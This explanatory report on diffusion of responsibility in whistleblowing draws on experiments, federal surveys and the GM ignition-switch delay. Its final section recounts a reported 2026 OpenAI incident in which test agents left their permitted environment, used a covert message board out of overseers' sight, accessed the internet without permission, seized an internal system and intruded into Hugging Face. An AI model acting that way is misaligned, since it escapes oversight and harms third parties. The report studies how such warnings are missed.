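| 20% | 100% | 16% | 58% |
| 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As doubt grows, the gap between one witness and five widens at first and closes only when the danger seems so unlikely that even a lone witness would keep quiet. People don't switch so abruptly from always reporting to never reporting, but the calculation suggests that the weak evidence in Brink and colleagues' experiment may have been close to the bottom row. The bystander effect could be larger with moderate evidence than with proof.

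Which row applies depends on the size of the possible harm. If an employee thinks preventing a disaster is worth a thousand times the trouble of reporting it, a 1% chance that the danger is real puts her in the top row. Weak evidence of a potential catastrophe may therefore lead a lone witness to act but lead each member of a group to wait for the others. This assumes that employees care about an outcome in proportion to its size, which is doubtful if most of the victims would be strangers.

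### Ambiguous signs from new technologies

The early signs of danger from a new technology are usually ambiguous. An engineer who notices that a new type of battery runs slightly hot has few past failures to compare it with. A researcher at an AI company who sees a model behave strangely in one test out of two hundred may not know whether the flaw is in the model or the test. If Brink and colleagues' result carries over to such cases, the main obstacle at this stage is deciding whether there is anything to report. Making one person responsible won't help much if that person also concludes the result is noise.

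Lowering the standard of evidence for a first report would help more. A company could list the kinds of result that staff must pass on even when they think there is an innocent explanation, and give somebody time to investigate them. The engineer would then only need to recognise that the battery's temperature was on the list, rather than decide whether the battery was dangerous. This would produce more false alarms, and if most reports lead nowhere, the people who receive them may start to ignore them.

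Diffusion is likely to matter more later, once many people know about a hazard. One engineer may know about the first hot battery and say nothing because she isn't sure. Over the following months more batteries run hot, and the figures appear in a weekly summary that thirty people read. The evidence is now strong enough that someone who alone knew of it would act, but each of the thirty can assume that somebody closer to the work is dealing with it. The experiments described here measured responses at a single point in time, so they did not test this sequence, but it follows from their results if knowledge of a hazard spreads as the evidence for it builds up.

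### When being the only witness makes people quieter

Sole knowledge had the opposite effect in another experiment, reported in *The Effects of Contextual and Wrongdoing Attributes on Organizational Employees’ Whistleblowing Intentions* (Robinson, Robertson and Curtis, 2012). The participants, professionals who might plausibly encounter fraud at work, were less likely to report wrongdoing when only they and the wrongdoer knew about it. Robinson and colleagues therefore describe whistleblowing as an exception to diffusion of responsibility.

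Their other results suggest a reason. Participants were also less likely to report when the wrongdoer was aware that they knew. If only one employee knows about a fraud and the wrongdoer knows who she is, he can easily guess who reported it. If six people know, any of them could have reported it, and the other five can confirm the reporter's account. Shared knowledge lets each witness leave the report to someone else, but it also protects her, so it could raise or lower reporting depending on how much she fears exposure.

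This might explain some of the disagreement with Brink and colleagues, who found the bystander effect only when the evidence was strong. A witness with strong evidence depends less on colleagues to back her up, so she loses less by being the only witness. This explanation is speculative, since the experiments may have differed in other ways, such as in how much the wrongdoer knew.

The seriousness of the wrongdoing mattered too. The professionals were more willing to report a financial misstatement when it was material, meaning large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts, and more willing to report theft than false accounts. A technical hazard may resemble false accounts more than theft, because the wrongdoing is less plain. A manager who chooses an optimistic reading of a safety test may sincerely believe it.

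The effect of other witnesses can also depend on who receives the report. In an experiment with lower-level employees, researchers varied whether the company or an outside party ran the reporting channel, whether there were bystanders, and how powerful the wrongdoer was. Employees were less willing to report when there were bystanders, but an outside channel weakened this effect. They were also more willing to report through the outside channel overall, although an earlier study reached a different conclusion.

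Diffusion of responsibility alone would not obviously produce that result. Even if an outside firm runs the hotline, each employee can still leave the call to another witness. The researchers thought an outside channel might protect anonymity better. Part of what looks like diffusion in a workplace may therefore be reluctance to be identified by colleagues, which a more private channel would reduce.

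One drawback of raising concerns privately is that colleagues can't follow an example they don't see. In *Every voice has its bright and dark sides*, Lin, Fatimah and colleagues combined an experiment with a study that sampled employees' experiences at work. Employees who saw a co-worker speak up tended to feel inspired and to speak up more themselves. This differs from the volunteer's dilemma, in which one person's report removes everyone else's reason to make one. Both can be true, because the employees may have been raising different points. Still, if one open objection can encourage others, it may break the kind of shared silence that makes a large group unreliable.

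### From stated intentions to actual reports

Much of this evidence concerns what people say they would do. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, notes that most empirical research on whistleblowing decisions measures intentions. A participant who reads about a fraud can say they would report it without having to face the accused manager. In a 2012 experiment that gave people a real opportunity to blow the whistle, only 9.4% did.

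The comparison between sole and shared knowledge would still be sound if participants in both groups overstated their willingness to speak up by the same amount, but they probably don't. A participant told that she is the only witness can see that a responsible person would speak up, while one whose colleagues also know has an acceptable reason to say she would stay silent. This difference would make a scenario exaggerate the bystander effect. A scenario could also understate the effect, because a busy employee has many chances to put off a conversation, while a participant has to choose an answer before moving to the next page.

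The survey at the electronics company avoids some of these difficulties, but the everyday concerns that employees take to their managers differ from rare catastrophic risks. An employee who has raised twenty small problems knows how her manager reacts and what consequences she faces, but she may never have told him that a product could kill someone. A greater danger gives her more reason to act, and the professionals in Robinson and colleagues' experiment were more willing to report the more serious misstatements. But reporting it may also require her to challenge a launch on which the company has spent years, which would make being wrong more damaging to her.

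An employee may doubt that it is her place to raise a concern. Four studies published in 2023 found that people with less power in an organisation felt less entitled to raise moral concerns, and that the size of the work group also affected how entitled they felt. She might therefore stay silent even if no colleague seemed likely to speak up instead. Unlike an engineer who assumes that the problem is already being dealt with, she would still have her doubt after learning that nobody else had reported it.

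Teams can tolerate less silence about catastrophic faults than about ordinary ones. If a team of five reports each ordinary fault 90% of the time, the manager will miss some but probably hear about them when they recur. A warning about a catastrophic fault may have only one chance to arrive in time, so a 10% rate of silence would be far too high. Experiments that compare average willingness to report give little guidance about such cases, so we also need to look at people who saw real wrongdoing and had to decide whether to report it.

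## What whistleblowing research says about who reports, and when

Suppose ten employees know that a colleague is falsifying invoices, and one of them tells the finance director, who stops it. A survey of the staff would find nine witnesses who kept quiet. The company's hotline records would contain one report, or none if the employee told the director in person, and no trace of the other nine. A researcher who reconstructs fraud cases from public documents would miss this one because it never became public.

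Researchers study real reporting mainly through surveys, hotline records and reconstructed cases, and each method has limits. Surveys count people rather than episodes. In the example, 90% of witnesses stayed silent even though the company learned what it needed to know. Hotline records count reports, and a rise could mean more wrongdoing or more trust in the hotline. Reconstructed cases cover only frauds that were eventually exposed, and they credit whoever exposed them. They may leave out an employee who warned her manager a year earlier and got nowhere.

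### How many witnesses report

The Merit Systems Protection Board, a US agency that hears federal employees' appeals and studies the civil service, has surveyed federal employees about reporting wrongdoing since 1980. In its first two surveys, about 70% of employees who knew first-hand of illegal or wasteful activity had not reported it (Merit Systems Protection Board, 1984). In the next survey, which 13,432 employees answered in late 1992, half of the witnesses had told someone other than a friend, relative or coworker (Merit Systems Protection Board, *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government*, 1993).

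Recent surveys of other workforces give rates in the same broad range. Kemp's *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved* describes a May 2024 survey of US employees by the polling company Gallup. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024) covers 16 countries. Ethisphere, a company that assesses corporate ethics programmes, has the newest and by far the largest set of answers. According to its *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), half of the employees who witness misconduct don't report it.

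| Survey | Who answered | Knew of wrongdoing | Witnesses who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 1983 | US federal employees | 23% | 30% |
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 1992 | 13,432 US federal employees | 18% | 50% |
| Gallup, 2024 | 21,543 US employees | 23% | 43% |
| Institute of Business Ethics, 2024 | 12,000 employees in 16 countries | 25% | 64% |
| Ethisphere, 2025 | Over 1.2 million responses from 98 companies | Not given | About 50% |

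Much of the variation probably comes from definitions. Gallup's definition of unethical behaviour ranges from disparaging a coworker to securities fraud, while the most common complaint among federal employees was waste caused by a badly managed programme. The 1992 rate rises from 50% to 62% if telling a friend, relative or coworker counts as a report. Ethisphere's figure comes from companies that let an outside firm question their staff about ethics, and these companies may take the subject more seriously than most.

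As the invoice example suggests, none of these figures measures the share of wrongdoing that stays hidden. The Merit Systems Protection Board warned that several respondents may have seen the same activity. If five people witness each episode and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it, management hears about 97% of episodes. Management could hear about far fewer if the same people always report and the rest never do.

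The rise in reporting from 30% to 50% between 1983 and 1992 is hard to explain by less fear of retaliation. Congress strengthened legal protection for federal whistleblowers in 1989, and the Board thought this might have helped. But 87% of the witnesses in 1992 said their agency had not told them their rights if someone retaliated. The share of reporters who said they had experienced reprisals or threats also rose, from 24% to 37%. Either employees spoke up more despite the greater danger, or the additional reports led to more reprisals.

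### Saying one would report

In the 1992 survey, all respondents, including those who had seen no wrongdoing, also estimated how likely they would be to blow the whistle on various kinds of people. The share who thought it likely ranged from 69% for an immediate supervisor to 92% for a contractor. Of the respondents who had witnessed wrongdoing, half had reported it.

The two groups are different people, and respondents may imagine wrongdoing that is worse and more obvious than what witnesses usually see. This explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The ranking suggests that people may find it easier to accuse an outsider than the person who appraises them.

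### The reasons that silent witnesses give

In 1992, witnesses who had not reported could choose any number of reasons from a list. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) describes a 2010 survey that instead asked all of its roughly 42,000 respondents what would affect, to some or a great extent, their decision about reporting if they saw wrongdoing tomorrow.

| Reason or concern | Silent witnesses, 1992 | Employees imagining a case, 2010 |
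|---|---|---|
| Nothing would be done | 59% | 54% |
| Retaliation at work (in 2010: suspension, demotion or dismissal) | 33% | 37% |
| Not enough evidence | 15% | 74% |
| Not sure whom to tell | 14% | 33% |
| Someone else had already reported it | 12% | 34% |
| It would get somebody into trouble | 10% | 33% |
| Not my responsibility | 6–10% | Not asked |
| Not serious enough | 6% | 58% |

The most common reason witnesses give for staying silent, by a wide margin, is that reporting would change nothing. It was also the most common in 1980 and 1983, when 53% of them gave it. Fear is second, and it rose from 20% to 37% between those two surveys. The two reasons are closer together in other surveys. Kemp reports 22% for the belief that no action would follow and 20% for fear of retaliation, and the Institute of Business Ethics found 34% for each.

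The reasons closest to diffusion of responsibility rank low. Between 12% and 22% of the silent witnesses in 1992 said that someone else had already reported the activity, that it was not their responsibility, or both. The figure is a range because respondents could choose several reasons. Kemp's list of top reasons includes neither of these two.

The 1992 list was not a good test of diffusion. Some of those who said that the activity had already been reported may have known that it had been, in which case their silence did the agency little harm. Others may have expected a colleague to report it soon, but the list had no option for them. The 2010 question was a better test because it asked about the belief that someone else had reported the wrongdoing. Thirty-four percent of employees said this belief would influence them, almost as many as the 37% who said they would worry about losing their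 job or rank. But people who are only imagining a case may give a sensible-sounding answer that has little to do with what they would actually do.

Like the students in the seizure experiment, witnesses may also fail to recognize this motive in themselves. Pride could distort their answers further, since it is easier to blame the employer by saying "Nothing would have been done" than to admit "I left it to somebody else."

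But diffusion of responsibility does not necessarily underlie the reasons people give for staying silent. Employees often have good grounds for thinking a report useless. One federal employee said in the 1992 survey that he or she had not told supervisors about waste because they seemed to know already and had chosen to ignore it. This person stayed silent because reporting seemed futile, so a reminder that reporting is each person's duty would not have helped. A study that compared shared with private knowledge might still mistake this silence for a bystander effect, since everybody knew and nobody spoke.

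On this evidence, fear and the belief that reporting is futile stop more reports of ordinary waste and misconduct than diffusion of responsibility does, though the size of the gap is uncertain. In a better survey, researchers would ask each witness how many colleagues also knew. They could then compare how often people reported when they alone knew and when others did too, and would depend less on the reasons witnesses give.

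### Seriousness and strength of evidence

Witnesses report wrongdoing more often when it is more serious. In 1992, 35% of people who had seen someone use an official position for personal benefit reported it, compared with 78% of those who had seen a danger to public health or safety. The second figure is imprecise because only about 5% of witnesses, or roughly 110 people, had seen such a danger. Although 96% of all respondents said that a threat to people's lives would be a very important reason to report, more than one in five of those who had seen a danger to the public did not report it.

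A more serious danger should weaken diffusion of responsibility as well as fear, because it raises the benefit of a report relative to what the reporter loses by making it. In Diekmann's game, if each of five witnesses would lose a tenth as much by reporting as they would gain from a report, each has a 44% chance of reporting, and the chance that all five stay silent is 5.6%. If the gain were ten times as large, those chances would be 68% and 0.3%. This assumes that the witnesses recognise how serious the danger is.

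Evidence was the leading concern in 2010, when 74% of employees said that having enough proof would affect their decision whether to report. Only 15% of the witnesses who stayed silent in the 1992 survey mentioned it. This may be because that survey counted people as witnesses only if they had personally observed the activity or obtained direct evidence of it, and told them to disregard rumours. Someone who only had a suspicion would not have been asked about reporting.

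The surveys describe people who were already convinced that something was wrong, which seriously limits their use for early intervention. They don't describe people who are still unsure, such as an engineer with one odd test result. To encourage such people to report, the Merit Systems Protection Board recommended that managers accept reasonable suspicion instead of proof.

Witnesses may also be less sure of what they saw when it happened outside their own workgroup. In 1992, 63% of witnesses had seen wrongdoing in another part of their agency. The Merit Systems Protection Board pointed out that outsiders can misjudge what they see because they don't know why a decision was made. They also have good reason to suppose that people closer to the problem are dealing with it, so uncertainty and diffusion of responsibility could easily reinforce each other.

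### A job that includes reporting

Giving someone the duty to report is the most direct remedy for diffusion of responsibility. Kemp found that 55% of leaders and managers who knew of unethical behaviour had reported it, compared with 39% of other employees. This fits the idea that a duty helps, but managers also have more power and may know better whom to tell.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) studied all the reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had brought each one to light. People and bodies with an explicit mandate to detect fraud made only 35% of the discoveries before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that tightened corporate accounting rules, and slightly more than half afterwards. The increase suggests that rules can make official watchdogs more effective, but others still uncovered nearly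 half of the frauds.

Seniority doesn't guarantee a report either. EY's *Global Integrity Report* found that 43% of board members had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves in the previous two years, compared with 19% of employees. This doesn't contradict Kemp's comparison, because EY's percentages include people who saw nothing, and directors may hear of more misconduct than their staff do. But four in ten directors also said they had suffered retaliation for a report or seen someone else face adverse consequences for reporting. A clear duty to report establishes who should act, but it may not reduce that person's fear of retaliation.

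### Supervisors and channels

Earlier research summarized in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) found that employees speak up more often to bosses who show they are willing to act on what they hear. Such bosses reduce both the fear of speaking up and the sense that it is futile. Their effect on diffusion of responsibility is less certain, because the survey at the electronics company found that employees held back more when their colleagues also got on well with the manager.

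A trusted channel mainly reduces fear. In 2010, 80% of federal employees said it would be important to them to report without disclosing their identity. In 1992, 20% of witnesses who had not reported wrongdoing had been afraid that their name would come out. But withholding a name does not guarantee safety. One inspector general, the head of an agency's internal investigations office, told the Merit Systems Protection Board that wrongdoers often work out from the circumstances who made a report. This is especially easy when there was only one witness.

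Only about 5% of the witnesses in 2010 had gone to an inspector general. But most of the 24 inspector general offices that answered the Board's questions called employees' disclosures very important, and one described complaints to its hotline as a primary source of investigations. The offices were judging their own service, so their answers aren't independent evidence that hotlines prevent harm. The answers do suggest that a channel can be valuable even when most staff never use it, provided that the few reports contain information investigators could not get otherwise.

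A hotline does little about diffusion of responsibility, but it helps people who don't know whom to tell. In 1992, 14% of witnesses who stayed silent gave that reason. Removing that obstacle would be inexpensive.

Telling employees about their legal rights may do less than expected. In 1992, witnesses who thought their rights would help them were no more likely to report than those who didn't, unless they also knew a lot about those rights. Training was more strongly associated with opinions in 2010, when 74% of employees who said their agency had explained their rights considered the protections against reprisal adequate, compared with 14% of those who said it had not. Neither result shows that training caused anyone to report.

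### Paying people to report

Employees exposed 19% of the corporate frauds in the 2007 version of Dyck and colleagues' study, more than industry regulators (16%) or the media (14%). That share still seems low, given how hard it must be to run a large fraud without any of the staff noticing. In some of the other cases, an employee may have warned a manager who did nothing, which the study's method would not reveal.

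Dyck and colleagues' explanation is that exposing fraud seldom pays. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes their conclusion that employees mostly seem to lose by it. The exception was employees who could bring a qui tam suit, a lawsuit over false claims against the government in which the person who supplies the evidence can keep part of the money recovered. The researchers found that such incentives affected fraud detection without increasing frivolous suits, and argued for extending them to other corporate fraud.

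Federal employees gave almost the opposite answer in 1992. Only 10% said a cash award would be a very important reason to report, and it came last of the ten factors listed. The Merit Systems Protection Board took this as a reason to doubt that cash rewards would produce many more reports.

The two findings can both be correct. An agency's award may be small compared with a share of a large fraud settlement, and people who choose public service may care less about money. But respondents may also dislike admitting that they would report for money. If so, they could also be reluctant to admit that they left the matter to somebody else, which is another reason to be cautious about how few say they did.

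A payment could address several obstacles to reporting. It compensates the reporter for damage to her career. If only the first person to come forward receives it, anyone who waits for a colleague to report may lose it, which counters diffusion of responsibility. A qui tam suit also lets her start a case herself, so she depends less on a manager who might ignore her. The model transfers poorly to safety because the payment is a share of the money from a fraud settlement, and repairing a dangerous fault in time recovers no money to share.

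### When the first report gets no answer

Witnesses are much more likely to tell a supervisor than someone outside their organization. In 2010, 33% of them told their immediate supervisor and 20% a more senior one, while about 2% told a member of Congress or congressional staff and fewer than 1% the news media. Half of the people in Gallup's survey who had reported something went to their manager first. The Merit Systems Protection Board suggested that people report to their supervisor because the supervisor is easy to reach, employers officially encourage it, and people may expect someone they know to take them more seriously than a stranger would.

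The first response to a report matters a great deal, because an unanswered report confirms the suspicion that speaking up is useless. In 2010, 90% of employees said it would be important to them that something be done about the activity they reported, but only 22% expected praise for disclosing wrongdoing. In Gallup's survey, 9% of those who stayed silent did so because an earlier report had gone badly.

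Experiments on fairness suggest that being ignored can be worse than never being asked. *When Voice Matters* (Bashshur and Oc, 2015) describes experiments by Folger and colleagues in which participants received unequal shares. Those who had stated their views without effect judged the procedure less fair than those who had been given no say. In another experiment, people whose views were ignored produced 41% less than people whose views were acted on. These participants were not reporting dangers, but an engineer whose manager never responds to a warning could well react the same way.

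Her colleagues may keep quiet for a different reason. If they know that she reported the fault, they can reasonably assume that somebody has dealt with it. Combined with her own sense that reporting is futile, this diffusion of responsibility means that a single unanswered message can silence a whole team.

A second report may still help in that situation. Suppose each manager has an 80% chance of acting on a warning. If two witnesses go to different managers who decide independently, the chance that at least one manager acts is 96%. A second report to the same distracted manager would add less.

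Many witnesses instead talk to each other. About 36% of those in the 2010 survey had told a coworker. Detert and colleagues studied 801 employees in 93 units of North American credit unions and found that units did better when people raised problems with a leader who could act on them, and worse when people raised them with coworkers who had little power to change anything. The poor performance could have led to the talk, since staff in a failing unit have more to complain about. But talk among coworkers may also do harm by turning a problem into an open secret.

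## General Motors: an ignition defect known to many committees

In February 2014, General Motors began recalling the Chevrolet Cobalt and similar small cars because of an ignition switch that its engineers had known to be weak before it went into production in 2002. Over those years, engineers, committees, investigators and lawyers all dealt with the switch or its consequences. GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to explain the delay, and his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. Valukas (2014) concluded in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that everyone had a responsibility to fix the problem and nobody took it. This closely matches the definition of diffusion of responsibility, though it describes some of those years much better than others.

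The switch turned so easily that a knock or a heavy key ring could move it out of the "Run" position while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the front airbags stopped working. Weinstein and Wild explain in *The General Motors Cobalt ignition failure case study* that GM had designed the airbags to stay off in the switch's other positions so that they wouldn't injure people in a parked car. A driver whose engine stalled on a bend could therefore hit a tree without the airbags inflating.

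GM recalled about 700,000 cars in February 2014 and eventually 2.6 million. It counted at least 13 deaths caused by the switch when Valukas reported and 15 by September 2015. By then, GM's compensation fund, which judged claims separately, had accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015).

### The committees, 2002 to 2006

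Tests of a prototype showed that the switch fell short of GM's specification, but the engineer in charge approved it anyway, according to the Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*. That engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, had set the specification himself, Fortune (2014) reported. The people who later investigated the Cobalt didn't learn of his decision until 2013, Valukas told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014). Shared responsibility can't explain this first mistake, because one engineer had the test results and the authority to reject the part.

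Cobalts began to stall in 2004, as the model was going on sale. Customers, journalists and GM's own staff experienced the stalls. GM's engineers considered several remedies but adopted none, citing lead time, cost and effectiveness, according to a GM chronology described by Just Auto. The engineers had classed the stalls as a matter of customer convenience rather than safety, and the problem kept that label as it moved through the company.

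Early in 2005, the ignition problem reached two committees that considered changes to cars already in production, CPIT and VAPIR. Valukas explains that VAPIR included engineers from across the vehicle so that they would recognise when a fault in one system affected another. It was the obvious place to ask how a stall affected the airbags, but nobody there made the connection. An engineer who worked on the steering may have assumed that an airbag specialist would speak up if the airbags were at risk, but this is only a guess because GM's committees rarely kept minutes.

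On 28 February 2005, GM sent its dealers a notice that mentioned possible stalls and suggested that customers take unnecessary items off their key chains, but it did not notify customers. A presentation to VAPIR the next day listed two "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM also rejected a change to the key head that would have cost less than a dollar a car and prevented many of the stalls. It approved a redesigned switch in response to later field reports, then cancelled it.

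The Product Investigations group, whose job was to find and remedy safety defects, also opened an inquiry into the problem in 2005 and closed it a month later, having found nothing to remedy. One product safety team tried to reproduce the problem drivers had reported by driving around a company car park, according to Insurance Journal (2014). In December, GM sent dealers a bulletin that repeated the advice about key chains.

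None of the committees reclassified the stalls from a convenience issue to a safety issue. Each new committee could also see that earlier ones had examined the stalls without alarm, which would have made it easier to believe they were harmless. This is closer to pluralistic ignorance than to diffusion of responsibility.

Valukas could not establish who had made the decisions. NAFUSA, an association of former US attorneys, quotes his statement that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" in *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). The World Socialist Web Site (2014) quotes another passage, in which he found that no single person owned any decision and that it was often hard to tell who had sat on the committees.

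In 2006, DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so anyone checking GM's records would think the part had never changed. He later told GM's safety engineers that he hadn't changed it, and in 2014 he said he could not remember approving the change.

### Lawyers, investigators and the recall, 2007 to 2014

By 2007, GM staff had noticed Cobalt crashes in which the airbags failed to inflate. Researchers at Indiana University and a state trooper in Wisconsin linked the failures to the ignition switch. GM's investigators did not, although the company's databases contained information that would have helped them. The switch's unchanged part number added to their confusion. Cars from the 2008 model year onwards had a markedly different crash record, which made no sense if every car had the same switch.

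Claims from the crashes went to GM's lawyers, who served on committees that valued and settled cases. ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, notes that some of them thought these committees had a function besides settling claims, while others did not. Valukas criticised the lawyers for failing to identify and report the pattern in the claims. Their disagreement about the committees' function is some of the best evidence of diffusion in the case. A lawyer who had settled three similar claims could leave the pattern to a colleague or to the engineers, because her job did not clearly require her to report it.

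In 2011, outside lawyers warned GM that it might have to pay punitive damages for failing to deal with the problem for so many years, but the investigation still languished. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Brutally tough' GM report sheds new light faulty ignition switch* (2014) quotes Valukas's finding that the officials overseeing the investigation set no timetables and did not demand action. In 2013, an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took two switches apart and found that they differed. GM took another ten months to order a recall. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that the committee responsible for recalls did not immediately hear about the deaths.

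Prosecutors gave a harsher account of the final delay. According to the Justice Department, investigators, some supervisors and some lawyers at GM knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags. Staff responsible for taking defects through the recall process kept the inquiry "offline", outside that process, until GM could fully explain the problem. Federal rules gave the company five days to report a safety defect, but GM took about 20 months. It later admitted failing to disclose the defect and misleading consumers.

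Diffusion of responsibility doesn't explain those 20 months well. The people who held up the recall knew of the danger, and dealing with it was their job. The case also shows that assigning a duty to particular people may not be enough if nobody checks that they carry it out promptly.

### The GM nod and the GM salute

The best-known part of Valukas's report is its account of two habits that witnesses described to him. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told him about the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and then leaves with no intention of carrying it out. Another witness described the "GM salute", in which people cross their arms and point at others to show that the responsibility belongs to someone else. GM Authority (2014) quotes Valukas as saying that this sense that someone else was responsible "permeated the Cobalt investigation for years".

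The salute resembles diffusion of responsibility, but engineers could have different reasons for it. One engineer may sincerely believe that the airbag team is handling the problem, while another may know that nobody is and point at the airbag team to avoid blame. Telling the first engineer that nobody has acted might be enough to make her act, but it would tell the second nothing new.

The nod can worsen diffusion of responsibility among people who weren't at the meeting. Suppose a committee agrees that somebody should compare old and new switches, but doesn't say who. Colleagues who hear about the meeting then have good reason to think the work is under way, so they would be less likely to raise the matter than if the committee had openly refused to act.

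Both descriptions come from interviews after the scandal broke, when witnesses had reason to blame the company's habits rather than their own decisions. We can't tell from them how often people nodded or pointed. According to Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, Valukas wrote that it was difficult to establish whether general cultural issues were to blame.

### Ignorance, cost and fear

If Valukas is right, the engineers in 2004 and 2005 did not connect the stalls with the airbags. In that case, ignorance explains their conduct better than diffusion of responsibility does, because they saw no danger that they could have left to someone else.

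The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, disputes this account. A car that loses its engine, power steering and power brakes on a motorway is dangerous even if its airbags work. The group's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* cites more than 300 safety recalls over stalling, and a court case that GM had lost over whether losing power on the road was a safety defect. It also faults Valukas for ignoring 2,004 claims of death and injury that GM itself had reported to the regulator for the recalled models. Not all of these claims necessarily involved the switch, but in a letter to Valukas the Center for Auto Safety (2014) argued that such reports had revealed deaths and injuries from it as early as 2004.

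Neither side is neutral, since the Center campaigns against carmakers and Valukas's law firm already worked for GM. The Justice Department's *Verified Complaint* (2015) records that prosecutors addressed their 2015 agreement with the company to him and two colleagues. The Center's point about stalling is still persuasive, because ignorance about the airbags can explain why the engineers saw no emergency, but not why they saw no safety problem at all.

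Cost mattered because GM had labeled the defect a matter of customer convenience. Barra reported that Valukas had found no evidence that any employee traded safety for cost, but a federal inspector general involved in the prosecution said that GM had rejected the cheaper fix, a change to the key, because of its cost. Both can be true if the engineers thought they were weighing money against an annoyance. Changing the key for all 2.6 million recalled cars would have cost less than $2.6 million. GM later forfeited $900 million to settle the criminal case.

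GM's internal accounting also discouraged people from volunteering. Aerossurance cites Valukas's explanation that anyone who wanted a change affecting other vehicles became responsible for its cost in those vehicles too. Suppose four car programmes share a switch, and a better one would cost each programme $1 million but be worth $2 million to it. The programmes would gain overall, but the manager who asked for the change would have to pay $4 million for a $2 million benefit to his own programme. Unlike a lone witness in Diekmann's game, he might do nothing even if he knew that nobody else would act, so reminding him of his responsibility would not help.

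Legal caution made it harder to establish who was responsible. Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Without notes on who agreed to do what, each person can later remember the task as somebody else's.

Employees also had reason to fear speaking up. Courtland Kelley, who had run a vehicle inspection programme at GM, sued the company in 2003, claiming that it was slow to deal with dangerous faults. He lost, and his career stalled. Steven Oakley, who succeeded him in a quality job and worked on the Cobalt, told Valukas's team that he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed, perhaps wrongly, that Kelley had lost the job for doing so.

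The federal auto safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, also missed signs of the defect and failed to hold GM to account, according to two Transportation Department reports described by Public Citizen. Fear inside GM cannot explain why the agency failed to intervene.

Diffusion of responsibility fits the period from 2007 to early 2012 best. Deaths were accumulating, and lawyers, investigators and managers each knew part of the story and could expect another department to pursue it. One determined person in charge of the problem might still have needed time to find the cause, because DeGiorgio's denial misled the investigators. But that person would have had a reason to take two switches apart, which nobody at GM did.

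### What GM changed

GM dismissed 15 employees and disciplined five others. In *GM CEO Mary Barra’s Remarks to Employees on Valukas Report Findings*, Barra (2014) described a new vice president for vehicle safety, 35 additional safety investigators and a recall process in which senior managers make the decisions. She also promoted Speak Up for Safety, a programme that encourages employees to report possible dangers quickly.

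The programme addresses the failure to report problems, which was only part of what went wrong. Employees, customers and journalists had all reported the stalls by 2005, and the committees received those reports. Giving a senior person authority over recalls deals more directly with the committees' failure to act, provided that the information reaches her.

Barra told employees to report failures to their supervisor and to contact her directly if that did not work. In Time, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader objected that few employees would risk their careers by following that sequence. The criminal settlement in 2015 put GM under an independent monitor for three years. Automotive Fleet's *GM Settles Criminal, Civil Ignition-Switch Cases* (2015) reports that the monitor would run a phone line for safety reports, which offered an alternative. According to the Justice Department's *United States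 v. General Motors Company*, he also had to examine whether GM passed allegations from lawsuits to the people who decide on recalls, a task that addressed the gap between the lawyers and the engineers.

By contrast, GM involved more people in changes to parts. No one can now order such a change alone, according to WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety ‘Failures,’ But Questions Remain*. A second reviewer would make a secret change like DeGiorgio's harder, but each reviewer could come to rely on the other unless GM specifies what each has to check.

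There is little evidence on whether the reforms worked. At a U.S. Senate hearing in July 2014, one senator called GM's record number of recalls a good sign. The number does suggest that the company had become more willing to act, but GM was then searching for old defects under pressure from Congress and prosecutors, so the recalls are weak evidence of the effect of Speak Up for Safety. A federal judge dismissed the criminal charges in September 2018, after the three-year agreement had ended. A better test of the reforms would be how long GM takes to decide on a recall after the first internal report of a new defect.

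## OpenAI, 2026: early warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, the agents left the environment they had permission to use and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had first noticed agents breaking their limits only about six weeks earlier, whereas GM's delay lasted more than a decade.

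In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI (2026) admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warning signs had contributed to the incident. It wrote that, with hindsight, some of these signs "should have triggered an earlier response". In a longer technical report published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have". "Should have" is closer to an admission that staff already had enough information to act on.

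### Who saw what

Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, which let agents communicate when they should have been working separately. The team also saw agents access the internet without permission. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, concluded from this that OpenAI knew in May that its models were exploiting a software flaw. But OpenAI did not say this, and the team may not have known how the agents got access.

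On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, a test of how well a model can hack, and found that the agents were using the message board. The staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal system, responders discovered that the agents had also taken control of it. The responders took the system offline and closed the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later said "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", according to WIRED.

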